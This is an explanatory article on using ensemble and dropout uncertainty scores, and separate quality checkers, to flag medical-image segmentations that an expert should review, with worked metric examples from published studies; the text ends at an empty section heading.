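# Flagging uncertain medical-image segmentations for expert review

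## Segmentation errors and the idea of flagging them

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to which anatomical structure. A segmentation model labels each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) in a CT or MRI scan as liver, stomach, tumour, or none of these. Experts once outlined all structures by hand, and they still outline many. A person takes three to five minutes to outline the muscles on one abdominal slice, while the software Yu and Wang (2026) tested in *Automated L3 Skeletal Muscle Segmentation for the Evaluation of Sarcopenia* takes three to five seconds.

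Most outlines that current models draw are good, but some are badly wrong, and the output file looks much the same in either case. Flagging means trying to find the wrong ones automatically, so that an expert can review only those.

### From a scan to a mask

The usual architecture is U-Net, a neural network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images. Its contracting half shrinks the image step by step to gather context, and its expanding half restores the resolution so that each pixel can receive its own label. For each class *k*, the last layer computes a number *a_k* at each pixel, and the softmax function, *p_k* = exp(*a_k*) / Σ_j exp(*a_j*), turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

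The software turns probabilities into an outline, or mask, by picking the most probable class at every voxel, as DeVries and Taylor (2018) describe in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*. If the only classes are muscle and background, the muscle mask consists of every voxel with a muscle probability above one half. This step discards information, since voxels at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. An ordinary model also labels every voxel in a scan unlike anything in its training data, because some class always has the highest probability.

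Much of the field now uses nnU-Net, which keeps the U-Net nearly unchanged and automates the choices around it, such as patch size and preprocessing (Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2019, *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*). By default, nnU-Net trains in five-fold cross-validation. It divides the training scans into five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts, with the fifth held back for testing. This is done to estimate accuracy on unseen scans and to choose between configurations, but it also produces five networks that learned from somewhat different data. Averaging their probabilities gives an ensemble, and comparing their masks shows where they disagree. Neither step requires further training.

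Running five 3D networks instead of one increased the time needed for a whole-body CT from about 15 seconds to 55 seconds in *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026), whose model labels 126 structures on several types of scan. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (2026) distinguishes a cross-validation ensemble, whose members each train on a different 80% of the scans, from a deep ensemble in the strict sense, whose members all train on the full set. It cites evidence that neither is consistently better on unfamiliar data.

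### What the masks are for

A mask is usually a step towards a measurement or a treatment plan. Multiplying the number of liver voxels by the volume of one voxel gives the volume of the liver. Radiotherapy planners need the outlines of the tumour and nearby healthy organs to decide where the dose should go. Muscle area on a single CT slice at the third lumbar vertebra is a simpler, common measurement that gives a fair estimate of whole-body muscle mass. In *Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment*, Ahmed, Parker and colleagues (2026) use it to look for cachexia, a wasting syndrome that affects roughly 80% of people with cancer.

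In each of these uses, a segmentation error carries through to later results. Someone who receives a spreadsheet of muscle areas may never see the outlines they were measured from, and checking every outline in a large 3D scan is slow.

### Measuring the error of one mask

The standard measure is the Dice score, which compares the model's mask *P* with an expert's mask *G*:

Dice = 2 |*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P*| + |*G*|)

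The Dice score is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no overlap. If an expert marks 100 pixels as muscle and the model marks 120, 90 of which the expert also marked, the score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 120) ≈ 0.82. The model has wrongly marked 30 pixels and missed 10.

Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the shared area by the combined area. For the same two masks it is 90 / 130 = 0.69. If a study defines failure as a score below 0.7, this mask would pass on Dice but fail on Jaccard. DeVries and Taylor used the Jaccard version for outlines of skin lesions.

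If the outline of a large organ has a thin spur running into its neighbour, the spur adds few voxels and barely changes the Dice score, which measures overlap. Surface distances detect such local errors. They are calculated from the distances between points on one outline and the nearest point on the other. The average surface distance is the mean of these distances, and the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) is the value that 95% of them stay below. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, reported HD95 alongside Dice for this reason.

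Area or volume error compares only the sizes of the two segmentations. In the example above it is 20%. If the model had marked 100 pixels but only 80 of them were in the right place, the area error would be zero and the Dice score 0.80. *External Validation of an Open-Source Model for Automated Muscle Segmentation in CT* (Erenstein, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap across 232 scans from an outside hospital. The model's muscle area differed from the expert's by only 0.12 cm² on average, yet the median scan had 3.9 cm² of wrongly labelled pixels, because excess and missing pixels cancel both within a scan and between patients. This can be harmless in a muscle study, which may need only the area, but a radiotherapy plan also needs the position.

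### A good average and a bad scan

A mean says little about its worst members. If 99 scans score 0.95 and one scores 0, the mean is still 0.94.

Yu and Wang tested their muscle model on 50 patients with advanced liver disease, most of whom had substantial fluid in the abdomen. The best single network had a mean Dice score of 0.937 and a worst case of 0.720. Averaging five networks in an ensemble gave the same mean but raised the worst case to 0.822. Fan and colleagues ran four commercial radiotherapy products on scans from 111 patients. Median Dice scores for the liver were between 0.92 and 0.95, but for one product the lowest score was 0.67 and the largest HD95 was 118 mm. The worst scores for tumours can be even lower. *Deep learning segmentation of paediatric brain tumours using diffusion-weighted MRI* reports some cases with a Dice score of zero, and cites an earlier study of childhood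 brain tumours in which 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, scored zero.

Segmentation errors often have ordinary causes. Fan and colleagues found that barium, a contrast agent that patients swallow before the scan, accounted for most of the bad stomach outlines. For one product it accounted for 21 of 25, and all 21 left out part of the stomach. Other outliers involved bile-duct stents, or a liver that reached across to the left ribs. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* reports a mean Dice score of 0.86 for typical chest patients and 0.78 for patients with a collapsed lung. A network learns from one collection of scans, and its accuracy tends to drop on new scanners, hospitals or patient groups, a problem known as distribution shift.

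Segmentation models can also do worse on some groups of patients than on others. Erenstein and colleagues found that their model did worse on underweight people, in whom a doctor would most want to detect muscle loss, and tended to overestimate their muscle.

Some low scores are caused by the hospital's own contours rather than the software. In Fan's study, 19 of one product's 25 kidney outliers occurred because those contours were inconsistent about including the renal pelvis (the funnel where urine collects).

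### The flagging decision

DeVries and Taylor complained that deep networks "fail silently" and proposed sending poor segmentations to a qualified person. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) describe a general version of this idea in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*. A scoring function gives each segmentation a single number, which is compared with a threshold fixed in advance. The software accepts masks on one side of the threshold, and an expert corrects or discards those on the other. Zenk and colleagues score confidence, so low values lead to rejection. If the score measures uncertainty instead, high values are flagged.

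A flag can apply to a whole scan or to a single structure within it. Hémon and colleagues score each structure separately, which makes sense if a radiotherapist can keep the liver outline and redraw only the stomach. Zenk and colleagues prefer one score per scan because a later analysis usually has to use or discard the whole result.

Judging a flagging rule requires scans with expert masks and a definition of failure, such as a Dice score below 0.7. Suppose segmentation fails on 10 of 100 scans, and the rule flags 20 scans, including 7 of the failures.

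| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Acceptable mask | 13 | 77 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable masks that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged masks that are failures. Coverage is the share of all cases that go through without review. For comparison, a rule that flags 20 scans at random would catch 2 failures on average, because 10% of scans are failures. The table below also shows a perfect score, which would put all 10 failures among the 20 flagged scans.

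| | Calculation | The rule | Random flags, on average | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 7 / 10 | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Specificity | 77 / 90 | 86% | 80% | 89% |
| Precision | 7 / 20 | 35% | 10% | 50% |
| Coverage | 80 / 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Failures among accepted cases | 3 / 80 | 3.75% | 10% | 0% |

A precision of 35% is better than it sounds, because with 20 flags and only 10 failures, no rule could exceed 50%. The expert will still find nothing seriously wrong in 13 of the 20 flagged scans. Accuracy would be a worse guide than precision. The rule classifies 84 of the 100 scans correctly, while a rule that never flags anything classifies 90 correctly but catches no failures.

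The result is also unlikely to be luck, because random flagging would catch 7 or more of the 10 failures only about once in 2,500 tries. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With only ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%, and many published test sets also contain few failures.

Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. At a hospital where only 2 scans in 100 fail, the rule with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 1.4 failures per 100 scans on average and raise about 14 false flags. Its precision would fall to 9%, so reviewers would see roughly ten good masks for every bad one among the flagged scans.

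All these figures treat failure as yes-or-no, so a Dice score of 0.69 counts the same as a score of 0.10. Selective risk avoids this by averaging the error among the accepted cases, with each case's error often set at 1 minus its Dice score. If acceptable masks in the example average 0.95 and failures average 0.50, the mean error over all 100 scans is 0.095. Among the 80 accepted scans it is (77 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.50) / 80, or about 0.067. Random flagging would leave it at 0.095 on average. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient gives the risk-coverage curve. Zenk and colleagues use the area under this curve as their main measure, where lower is better. They argue that this measure reflects both how few errors a system makes and how well it ranks them. That seems right for comparing complete systems, though a hospital that already has its model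 will still want to know the sensitivity at a workload its experts can handle.

Hémon and colleagues counted a structure as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7, and ranked structures by how much five networks disagreed about them. On CT and MRI scans from outside the training data, between 10% and 23% of structures failed, depending on the network and the type of scan. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of structures would have caught 75% of failures for one network design and 81% for the other, compared with 20% for random review. The uncertainty score's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable case, was 0.92 to 0.94 (a random score gives 0.5). These figures leave out structures that the model missed entirely, 75 for one design and 88 for the other, because a structure with no predicted voxels has nothing to score.

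Researchers disagree about how to catch segmentation errors. Some rely on the model's own uncertainty, and others on a separate checker that judges the finished mask. A third group accepts either kind of score only with a threshold that carries a statistical guarantee about the errors missed. The most cautious want an expert to review every case. They disagree about how large an error must be to count, whether the scores track real errors, and which failures the scores miss. They also disagree about how much review a given threshold requires and whether flags help experts review better.

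## The view that a model's own uncertainty reveals its errors

Some researchers use a segmentation model's own predictions to look for its errors. They obtain several predictions for one scan, measure how much they differ, and send the scan to an expert if the differences are large. This doesn't require an expert mask of the new scan, so a hospital can do it for every patient.

Two different outlines of the same liver cannot both be right, so disagreement between two networks proves that at least one has made an error, even when nobody knows the correct outline. Suppose their masks have a Jaccard index of 0.6. The Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the index, obeys the triangle inequality, so the two masks' distances from the correct mask must add up to at least 0.4. At least one mask therefore has a Jaccard index of 0.8 or lower against the correct one, which corresponds to a Dice score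 of 0.89 or lower. The average of the two predictions may still be better than either.

Agreement between networks proves much less than disagreement, because five networks can all leave out the same part of a stomach. The view therefore depends on the empirical claim that networks seldom agree on a wrong outline. There is some reason to expect this, because training pushes every network towards the same answers on images like those in the training set, but nothing forces them to agree on other images, so their answers there should differ. However, networks that share a design and a training set may learn the same mistake.

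A practical advantage of using the model's own uncertainty is that judging the masks doesn't require a second model. Roy, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bayesian QuickNAT* that a second model may make errors of its own.

Running the network once and using the softmax probability it gives each voxel would be simpler still, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often mistake this output for the model's confidence. In their illustration, the model gives a probability of 1 to a point far from all the training data. They wanted a measure of uncertainty that would be high for such inputs, so that a system could pass them to a person, as a post office might with an unreadable zip code.

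### Three ways to get repeated predictions

Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, builds on a training technique called dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Normally all units are active after training. Monte Carlo dropout instead leaves dropout on and runs the same scan through the network many times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. The average of the resulting probability maps gives the segmentation, and their spread gives the uncertainty.

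Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. On this interpretation, each run samples one of the many networks compatible with the training data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell questioned this interpretation, arguing that a true Bayesian posterior has to depend on the data, while practitioners often choose the dropout rate without regard to it. They found it more plausible to see dropout as an average over many networks with shared weights.

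Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks that share no weights. Each network, of five by default, trains on the whole training set, but with different random starting weights and the examples in a different random order. The team also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, and found that it made performance worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Each of nnU-Net's cross-validation networks trains on 80%, more than a bagged network but less than a network in a deep ensemble.

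The drawback of an ensemble is that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of networks. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that ensembles seldom have more than five to ten members for this reason. Sharing most of the network between members reduces the computation. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes an ensemble with a single encoder, which extracts features from the image, and several separately initialised decoders.

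Test-time augmentation runs the same network on altered copies of an image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) gave the method a mathematical basis in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*. They treat a scan as one of many images the scanner could have produced of the same anatomy, with the patient in a different position or with different noise. For each run, the software applies a random transformation to the scan, runs the network, and reverses the transformation on the resulting mask so that all the masks line up. For MRI slices of fetal brains, they used flips, rotations by any angle, rescaling to between 80% and 120%, and added noise. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 runs for these slices and about 40 for 3D scans of brain tumours.

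The transformations must leave the correct labels unchanged. A fetus can lie at any angle, so rotating the image is harmless. But flipping an abdominal CT scan from left to right puts the liver on the wrong side, and a network trained without flipped scans may then fail for reasons unrelated to the patient.

| | What varies | Extra training | Typical number of runs per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units of one network are active | None, if the network already uses dropout | 15–50 |
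| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of the training data | Usually 4–9 more networks | 5–10 |
| Test-time augmentation | Position, size or noise of the image | None | 6–40 |

Wang and colleagues compared augmentation with dropout on the same trained networks. In several of their fetal brain images, dropout gave low uncertainty to regions the network labelled wrongly, and marked little as uncertain except the border. Augmentation marked more of the mislabelled regions. It also improved the segmentation, raising the U-Net's mean Dice score from 0.919 to 0.929, compared with 0.920 for dropout.

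In a more recent comparison, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested both methods on retinal blood vessels. The AUROC for finding wrongly labelled pixels was 0.881 with six flips and rotations but 0.722 with 30 dropout runs, which took three times as long. However, Maganti had put dropout only at the end of the network. In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Maganti and Gowda (2026) spread it over many layers. With variance as the score, the AUROC on DRIVE, one of the same retinal datasets, was 0.858 for six augmented copies, 0.839 for six dropout runs and 0.857 for 50 dropout runs. Much of the original gap probably came from the placement of the dropout layers.

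Maganti and Gowda also trained five-member ensembles. These beat augmentation on a second retinal dataset and on skin lesions, and did not differ significantly from it on intestinal polyps. On DRIVE they did clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.806. DRIVE had only 16 training images, and five networks trained on so few may well make similar mistakes.

### Scores for one voxel

Whatever the source of the predictions, the next step is to turn them into a number. Let *p*_1, …, *p_T* be the probabilities of muscle that *T* predictions give to one voxel, and let *p̄* be their mean. With two classes, muscle and background, the entropy of a probability *p* is

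*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at *p* = 0.5. The table shows the common scores for a voxel to which five networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.70.

| Score | Formula | Value | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | (1/*T*) Σ (*p_t* − *p̄*)² | 0.068 | Epistemic |
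| Predictive entropy | *H*(*p̄*) | 0.61 | Total |
| Expected entropy | (1/*T*) Σ *H*(*p_t*) | 0.45 | Aleatoric |
| Mutual information | *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*T*) Σ *H*(*p_t*) | 0.16 | Epistemic |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | √variance / *p̄* | 0.37 | None agreed |

The variance is the average of the squared differences from the mean, which are 0.04, 0.01, 0.04, 0.25 and 0, so it is 0.068. Most of it comes from the one network that gave 0.2. Predictive entropy depends only on the mean, so it is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. Expected entropy is the average of the five networks' separate entropies, which are 0.33, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.61, so it is 0.45. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, or 0.16.

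Suppose instead that all five networks had given 0.70. The mean and the predictive entropy would still be 0.70 and 0.61, but the variance and the mutual information would both be zero, because the networks agree. Predictive entropy is high when a voxel's average probability is near 0.5, whether each network gives a probability near 0.5 or half of them predict muscle and the rest predict background. Variance and mutual information measure only the disagreement between networks.

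Maganti prefers mutual information to variance, arguing that variance is high near a mean of one half even if all runs agree. That is true of the variance of the label, *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), which would be 0.21 in both examples, but the variance of the predictions across runs is zero when the runs agree.

Wang and colleagues calculated predictive entropy from votes instead of the averaged probability. They turned each prediction into a label and took the entropy of the labels. Four of the five networks above would vote for muscle, which gives *H*(0.8) = 0.50 instead of 0.61. Two studies that report "entropy" may therefore have calculated different quantities, so a threshold from one cannot be assumed to work for the other.

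The CV is awkward for a single voxel because it depends on which class is measured. In the example, the CV for muscle is 37%. The same predictions give background probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, which have the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.30, so the CV for background is 87%. The CV also becomes very large where the mean is close to zero, as it is for nearly all voxels outside the muscle. A voxel with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a CV of 100%, although no network comes close to labelling it as muscle. Variance and entropy do not have this problem.

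Several other scores use only a single probability. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, inverse confidence is 1 minus the higher probability, and a third score is the distance of *p* from one half. As Maganti and Gowda point out, these scores and entropy all rank voxels identically if there are only two classes. The margin is |2*p* − 1|, which is twice the distance from one half, and entropy falls steadily as that distance grows. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90 have distances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40 and entropies of 0.67, 0.65 and 0.33. If an expert can review the 10% most uncertain voxels, all of these scores select the same ones.

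The equivalence holds only when all the scores use the same probability, so the entropy of an ensemble's average can still give a different ranking from the margin of one network. It also fails with three or more classes. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have the smallest possible margin, but their entropy is 0.69, which is lower than the entropy of 1.00 for probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225.

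Two uncertainty scores that rank voxels identically can still differ on which scan to flag when they are averaged over a structure. Suppose one structure has two voxels with predicted probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, and another has two voxels at 0.75. Average inverse confidence is slightly higher for the first structure (0.26 against 0.25), but average entropy is clearly higher for the second (0.56 against 0.40).

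Maganti and Gowda compared single-probability scores, which need no repeated runs, with the spread across augmented copies for nine combinations of dataset and network. The spread was better at finding errors in seven of them, though only by a small margin on average, and the single-probability score was better in the other two. Gal and Ghahramani's warning about softmax seems to matter less for ordinary errors, many of which lie along borders where the probability is already near one half. It should matter more for scans unlike the training data.

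### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The last column of the voxel table refers to two kinds of uncertainty that are distinguished throughout this literature. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image, such as a tumour that fades gradually into healthy tissue, and would remain no matter how many scans the model trained on.

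Entropy seems to offer a neat way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If we knew which of the five networks was right, the only uncertainty left would be the entropy of that network's prediction. Since we don't know, we average the five networks' entropies to get the expected entropy. The rest of the total must come from not knowing which network to believe, so it is epistemic. In the example, 0.45 of the 0.61 nats would be aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic.

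Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the interpretation. They argue that mutual information should be highest under complete ignorance, which is usually represented by an ensemble whose predictions spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The mutual information of that ensemble is only 0.19 nats, compared with 0.69 if half of the networks give 0 and the other half give 1. The aleatoric part can be unreliable too, because it is an average over the networks' own probabilities. If the networks have learned little, their estimate of the noise in the image is also poor.

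Experiments support these doubts. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither the entropy method nor a common alternative separated the two kinds of uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) still describes the entropy split as the most widely used, but adopts a variance-based version that avoids some of its faults. For the example voxel, the label's variance (0.21) is the sum of the average variance within each prediction (0.142) and the variance between predictions (0.068).

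The spread in predictions from augmentation can reflect epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues classify it as aleatoric because augmentation changes the image, and they classify the spread from dropout as epistemic because dropout changes the network. But if a network labels a voxel differently after the image is rotated by 90 degrees, it has not learned that orientation is irrelevant. Further training could correct that, so the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual definition.

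The distinction may not matter much for flagging, since a blurred tumour border and an unfamiliar scanner can both lead to a bad mask, and an expert should see the scan in either case. It is more useful for deciding what to do afterwards, because more training data could help with the unfamiliar scanner but not with the blurred border.

### Scores for a whole structure

An expert reviews organs or scans, so the hospital needs one uncertainty score for each. One method averages the voxel scores over the structure. Others compare the finished masks directly.

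The simplest comparison uses size. Suppose five networks measure the muscle on one CT slice as 140, 142, 139, 150 and 129 cm². The mean is 140 cm² and the standard deviation is 6.7 cm², so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 6.7 / 140 = 4.8%. The CV is easy to explain to a doctor, and it describes the measurement that a muscle study reports. Because it is relative to the mean, it puts large and small structures on the same scale.

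Software packages differ in how they calculate the standard deviation. The figure of 6.7 comes from dividing the sum of squares by five. Many statistics programs divide by four, which gives a CV of 5.4%. A rule that flags scans with a CV above 5% would flag this scan only with the second formula. The difference shrinks with more predictions, but ensembles usually have only about five.

A more serious weakness is that the CV of area ignores position. If three networks each mark 100 pixels in three entirely different places, the CV is zero. Pairwise Dice would detect this. It is the average Dice score over all pairs of the *N* masks *S*_1, …, *S_N*:

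pairwise Dice = 2 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ_{*i*<*j*} Dice(*S_i*, *S_j*)

Five masks make 10 pairs, and 15 masks make 105. A stricter measure is the intersection over union (IoU) of all the masks together, which divides the number of voxels that every mask includes by the number that at least one mask includes.

| Three masks | CV of area | Pairwise Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels each, in three separate places | 0% | 0 | 0 |
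| 90, 100 and 110 pixels, each inside the next | 8.2% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Identical | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Completely separate masks are rare, but smaller shifts are more common. Two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by two pixels, have a CV of zero and a pairwise Dice of 0.80. In the table's second row, the masks lie in the same place and differ only in size. This difference is clearer from the CV, while the pairwise Dice of 0.93 suggests close agreement. *OpenBrain* (2026), a collection of brain scans with automatically generated labels, therefore checks each label map with both measures.

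None of the measures in the table can show whether three identical masks are correct. If all five networks overestimate the muscle's size by 20%, the CV is still zero.

IoU also tends to fall as the number of predictions rises, because each additional mask can only shrink the shared region or enlarge the combined one. A threshold chosen for 5 predictions would therefore be too strict for 15. Pairwise Dice doesn't tend to fall in this way because it is an average.

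### Bayesian QuickNAT

Roy and colleagues compared these structure scores in an early and influential test, posted in 2018 and published in *NeuroImage* in 2019. They started with QuickNAT, which divides a brain MRI scan into 33 structures. It combines the results of three 2D networks, one each for front, side and top views of the brain. They trained it first on 581 scans with labels from an older program, FreeSurfer, and then on 15 scans with manual labels.

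To obtain repeated predictions, they added dropout after every block of the network, with a rate of 0.2. Other rates reduced the accuracy. They then ran each scan through the network 15 times, which took less than two minutes. They chose 15 after testing between 3 and 18 runs. The mean Dice score stayed between 0.80 and 0.81, but the map of voxel uncertainty became more stable with each increase and had nearly settled by 15 runs.

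Roy and colleagues calculated four scores for each structure: the CV of its volume, the pairwise Dice, the IoU and the average voxel entropy. The first three need only the finished masks, at about 200 kilobytes each, while entropy needs the full probability maps, at about 2 gigabytes each.

The test covered 15 scans from the same collection as the manual training labels (MALC) and three collections new to the network. ADNI includes scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, CANDI contains scans of children with psychiatric disorders, and IBSR has scans with low resolution and poor contrast. The table gives the correlation of each score with the true Dice score. If CV and entropy are useful, they should correlate negatively with Dice.

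| Collection | Scans | Mean Dice | CV of volume | Mean entropy | Pairwise Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALC | 15 | 0.88 | −0.81 | −0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ADNI | 29 | 0.83 | −0.71 | −0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| CANDI | 13 | 0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| IBSR | 18 | 0.81 | −0.76 | −0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

These are strong correlations, and they hold for scans from outside the training data, where a hospital would need them most. IoU did best or tied for best in every collection, and it differed from the Dice score by an average of only 0.02 to 0.07. When Roy and colleagues sorted structures into bad (Dice below 0.6), medium, and good (0.8 or above), IoU put 80 to 88% of them in the right group without any training for this task. Of the four worst cases they show, the one with the lowest confidence was the worst segmentation in the CANDI collection, from a scan of a five-year-old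 who had moved in the scanner.

Each data point in the plots is one structure in one scan, so the correlation mixes differences between structures with differences between scans. Small structures tend to have lower Dice scores and less stable masks than large ones, and this alone would produce some correlation. A hospital that wants to know which of 100 hippocampus outlines to check needs the correlation to hold within a single structure, where it could be weaker.

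The other reason is that few segmentations failed badly. Roy and colleagues report that no real scan had a Dice score below 0.5. To test failures, they added artificial noise to the MALC scans. At the highest noise level, the mean Dice score, which measures accuracy, fell from 0.88 to 0.37, and the mean IoU fell further, from 0.88 to 0.22. But noise across a whole image is easy to notice, and this result is weak evidence of how the IoU would respond to errors on a clean scan with unusual anatomy. Later studies of other tasks, such as *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025), found weaker correlations.

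The entropy score in this study also differs from predictive entropy. Roy and colleagues' formula adds up −*p* ln *p* over the 15 runs and over the structures. Apart from the treatment of background, this is 15 times the expected entropy, which others read as aleatoric uncertainty but Roy and colleagues call model uncertainty. If a voxel's probability were 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half, the predictive entropy would be at its maximum of 0.69, but this formula would give zero. It would therefore miss the most extreme disagreement between runs, which may partly explain why entropy did worse than pairwise Dice in all four collections.

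Roy and colleagues also used the scores to give uncertain segmentations less weight, instead of discarding them, when estimating how disease affects brain volume. They tested this on the 29 ADNI scans, for which manual outlines provide the right answer. For the hippocampus, the estimated effect of Alzheimer's disease was 1.149 with manual outlines, 1.282 with the automatic ones, and 1.191 after weighting by IoU. They write that weighting brought the estimate closer to the manual one for all structures. By their own figures, however, all three kinds of weighting made the estimate worse for the lateral ventricle, where the unweighted estimate was already almost exact.

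### A brain-scan tool that warns its user

In *Multi-Modal Segmentation of 3D Brain Scans Using Neural Networks*, Zopes, Platscher and colleagues (2021) added warning thresholds to the uncertainty score. They trained separate networks to outline 27 brain structures on CT and on three types of MRI scan, and copied the dropout rate of 0.2 and the 15 runs from Bayesian QuickNAT. Their software averages the CV of each structure's volume over all structures and warns the user if the average exceeds 1.0% for T1-weighted MRI, the standard type for brain anatomy, or 2.5% for CT and the other two types of MRI.

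The correlation between CV and Dice score was between −0.85 and −0.98, depending on the type of scan. These correlations look even stronger than those of Roy and colleagues, but they come from only five or six test scans per type. With six scans, a correlation of −0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.38 to −0.99. All the scans were of healthy people, and the reference labels came from FreeSurfer, not from experts. Zopes and colleagues do not report how many bad segmentations the warning catches or how often it is a false alarm. Their thresholds are best seen as an early demonstration that such a warning is easy to build. The need for two different values for one body part also suggests that a CV threshold will not transfer to another model or organ without new testing.

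### What recent studies use

Research in 2026 still relies on the same scores, but the predictions now more often come from ensembles. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain tumours, uses a deep ensemble because researchers widely report it to be among the strongest methods, and leaves comparison with dropout and augmentation to later work. *Improving Clinical Target Volume Segmentation Accuracy using Anatomical Priors and Active Learning* (2026) uses the five networks from nnU-Net's cross-validation to outline the radiotherapy target in a stomach cancer trial. It uses the standard deviation of their probabilities at each voxel to identify cases that are likely to contain errors.

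Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*, trained several nnU-Nets from different starting weights and split the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Averaging the networks raised the mean Dice score from 0.601 to 0.620. Epistemic uncertainty was consistently high where the model had marked a lesion that did not exist, but it varied much more where the model had missed a real one. It was therefore less reliable for finding missed lesions than for finding false positives.

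An ensemble can also combine entirely different programs, which should reduce the risk of shared mistakes because the programs differ in design and training data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three programs that outline the hippocampus and flagged the cases with the highest entropy. The flags covered up to 35% of all cases and caught 91.7% of the failures, with a precision of 44.2%. These figures imply that about one outline in six was a failure, so random flags would have had a precision of about 17%. Along with Hémon and colleagues' test, this study is among the better evidence for the view, because it counts failures caught instead of reporting a correlation.

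The choice of method still needs testing for each task. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) compared 39 ways of obtaining predictions on images of street scenes, including a single run, and calculated 11 uncertainty scores. No combination of dataset and network gave a repeatable improvement over a single run. Some combinations improved results by a wide margin and others made them worse. They suggest starting with a single run where mistakes do little harm. A hospital could start the same way on old scans that already have expert masks, and adopt an ensemble only if it catches more failures.

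## The view that a separate checker should judge the segmentation

A network that has learned the wrong thing can make confident mistakes. If every stomach in the training scans was dark, a network may label a stomach full of bright barium as something else with a probability of 0.99, and four more networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. Researchers who hold this view want a separate tool built to recognise bad masks, because they do not expect more predictions from the same kind of model to help.

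Kohlberger, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Segmentation Error Without Ground Truth*, made an early case for a separate checker. Their segmentation software placed each organ's surface where a classifier gave the highest probability of a boundary. Across 2,173 organ masks from CT scans, the average of those probabilities, a natural measure of confidence, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the true Dice score. A separate model trained to predict the Dice score reached 0.79. The classifier's probabilities could identify the best position for each piece of the surface but were a poor guide to the quality of the whole outline. This software predates modern segmentation networks, so the result is weak evidence of how a deep ensemble would compare.

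A hospital could also use a separate checker with a commercial product that doesn't output its probabilities, since most of the methods below need only the scan and the finished mask.

### Predicting the Dice score from the scan and the mask

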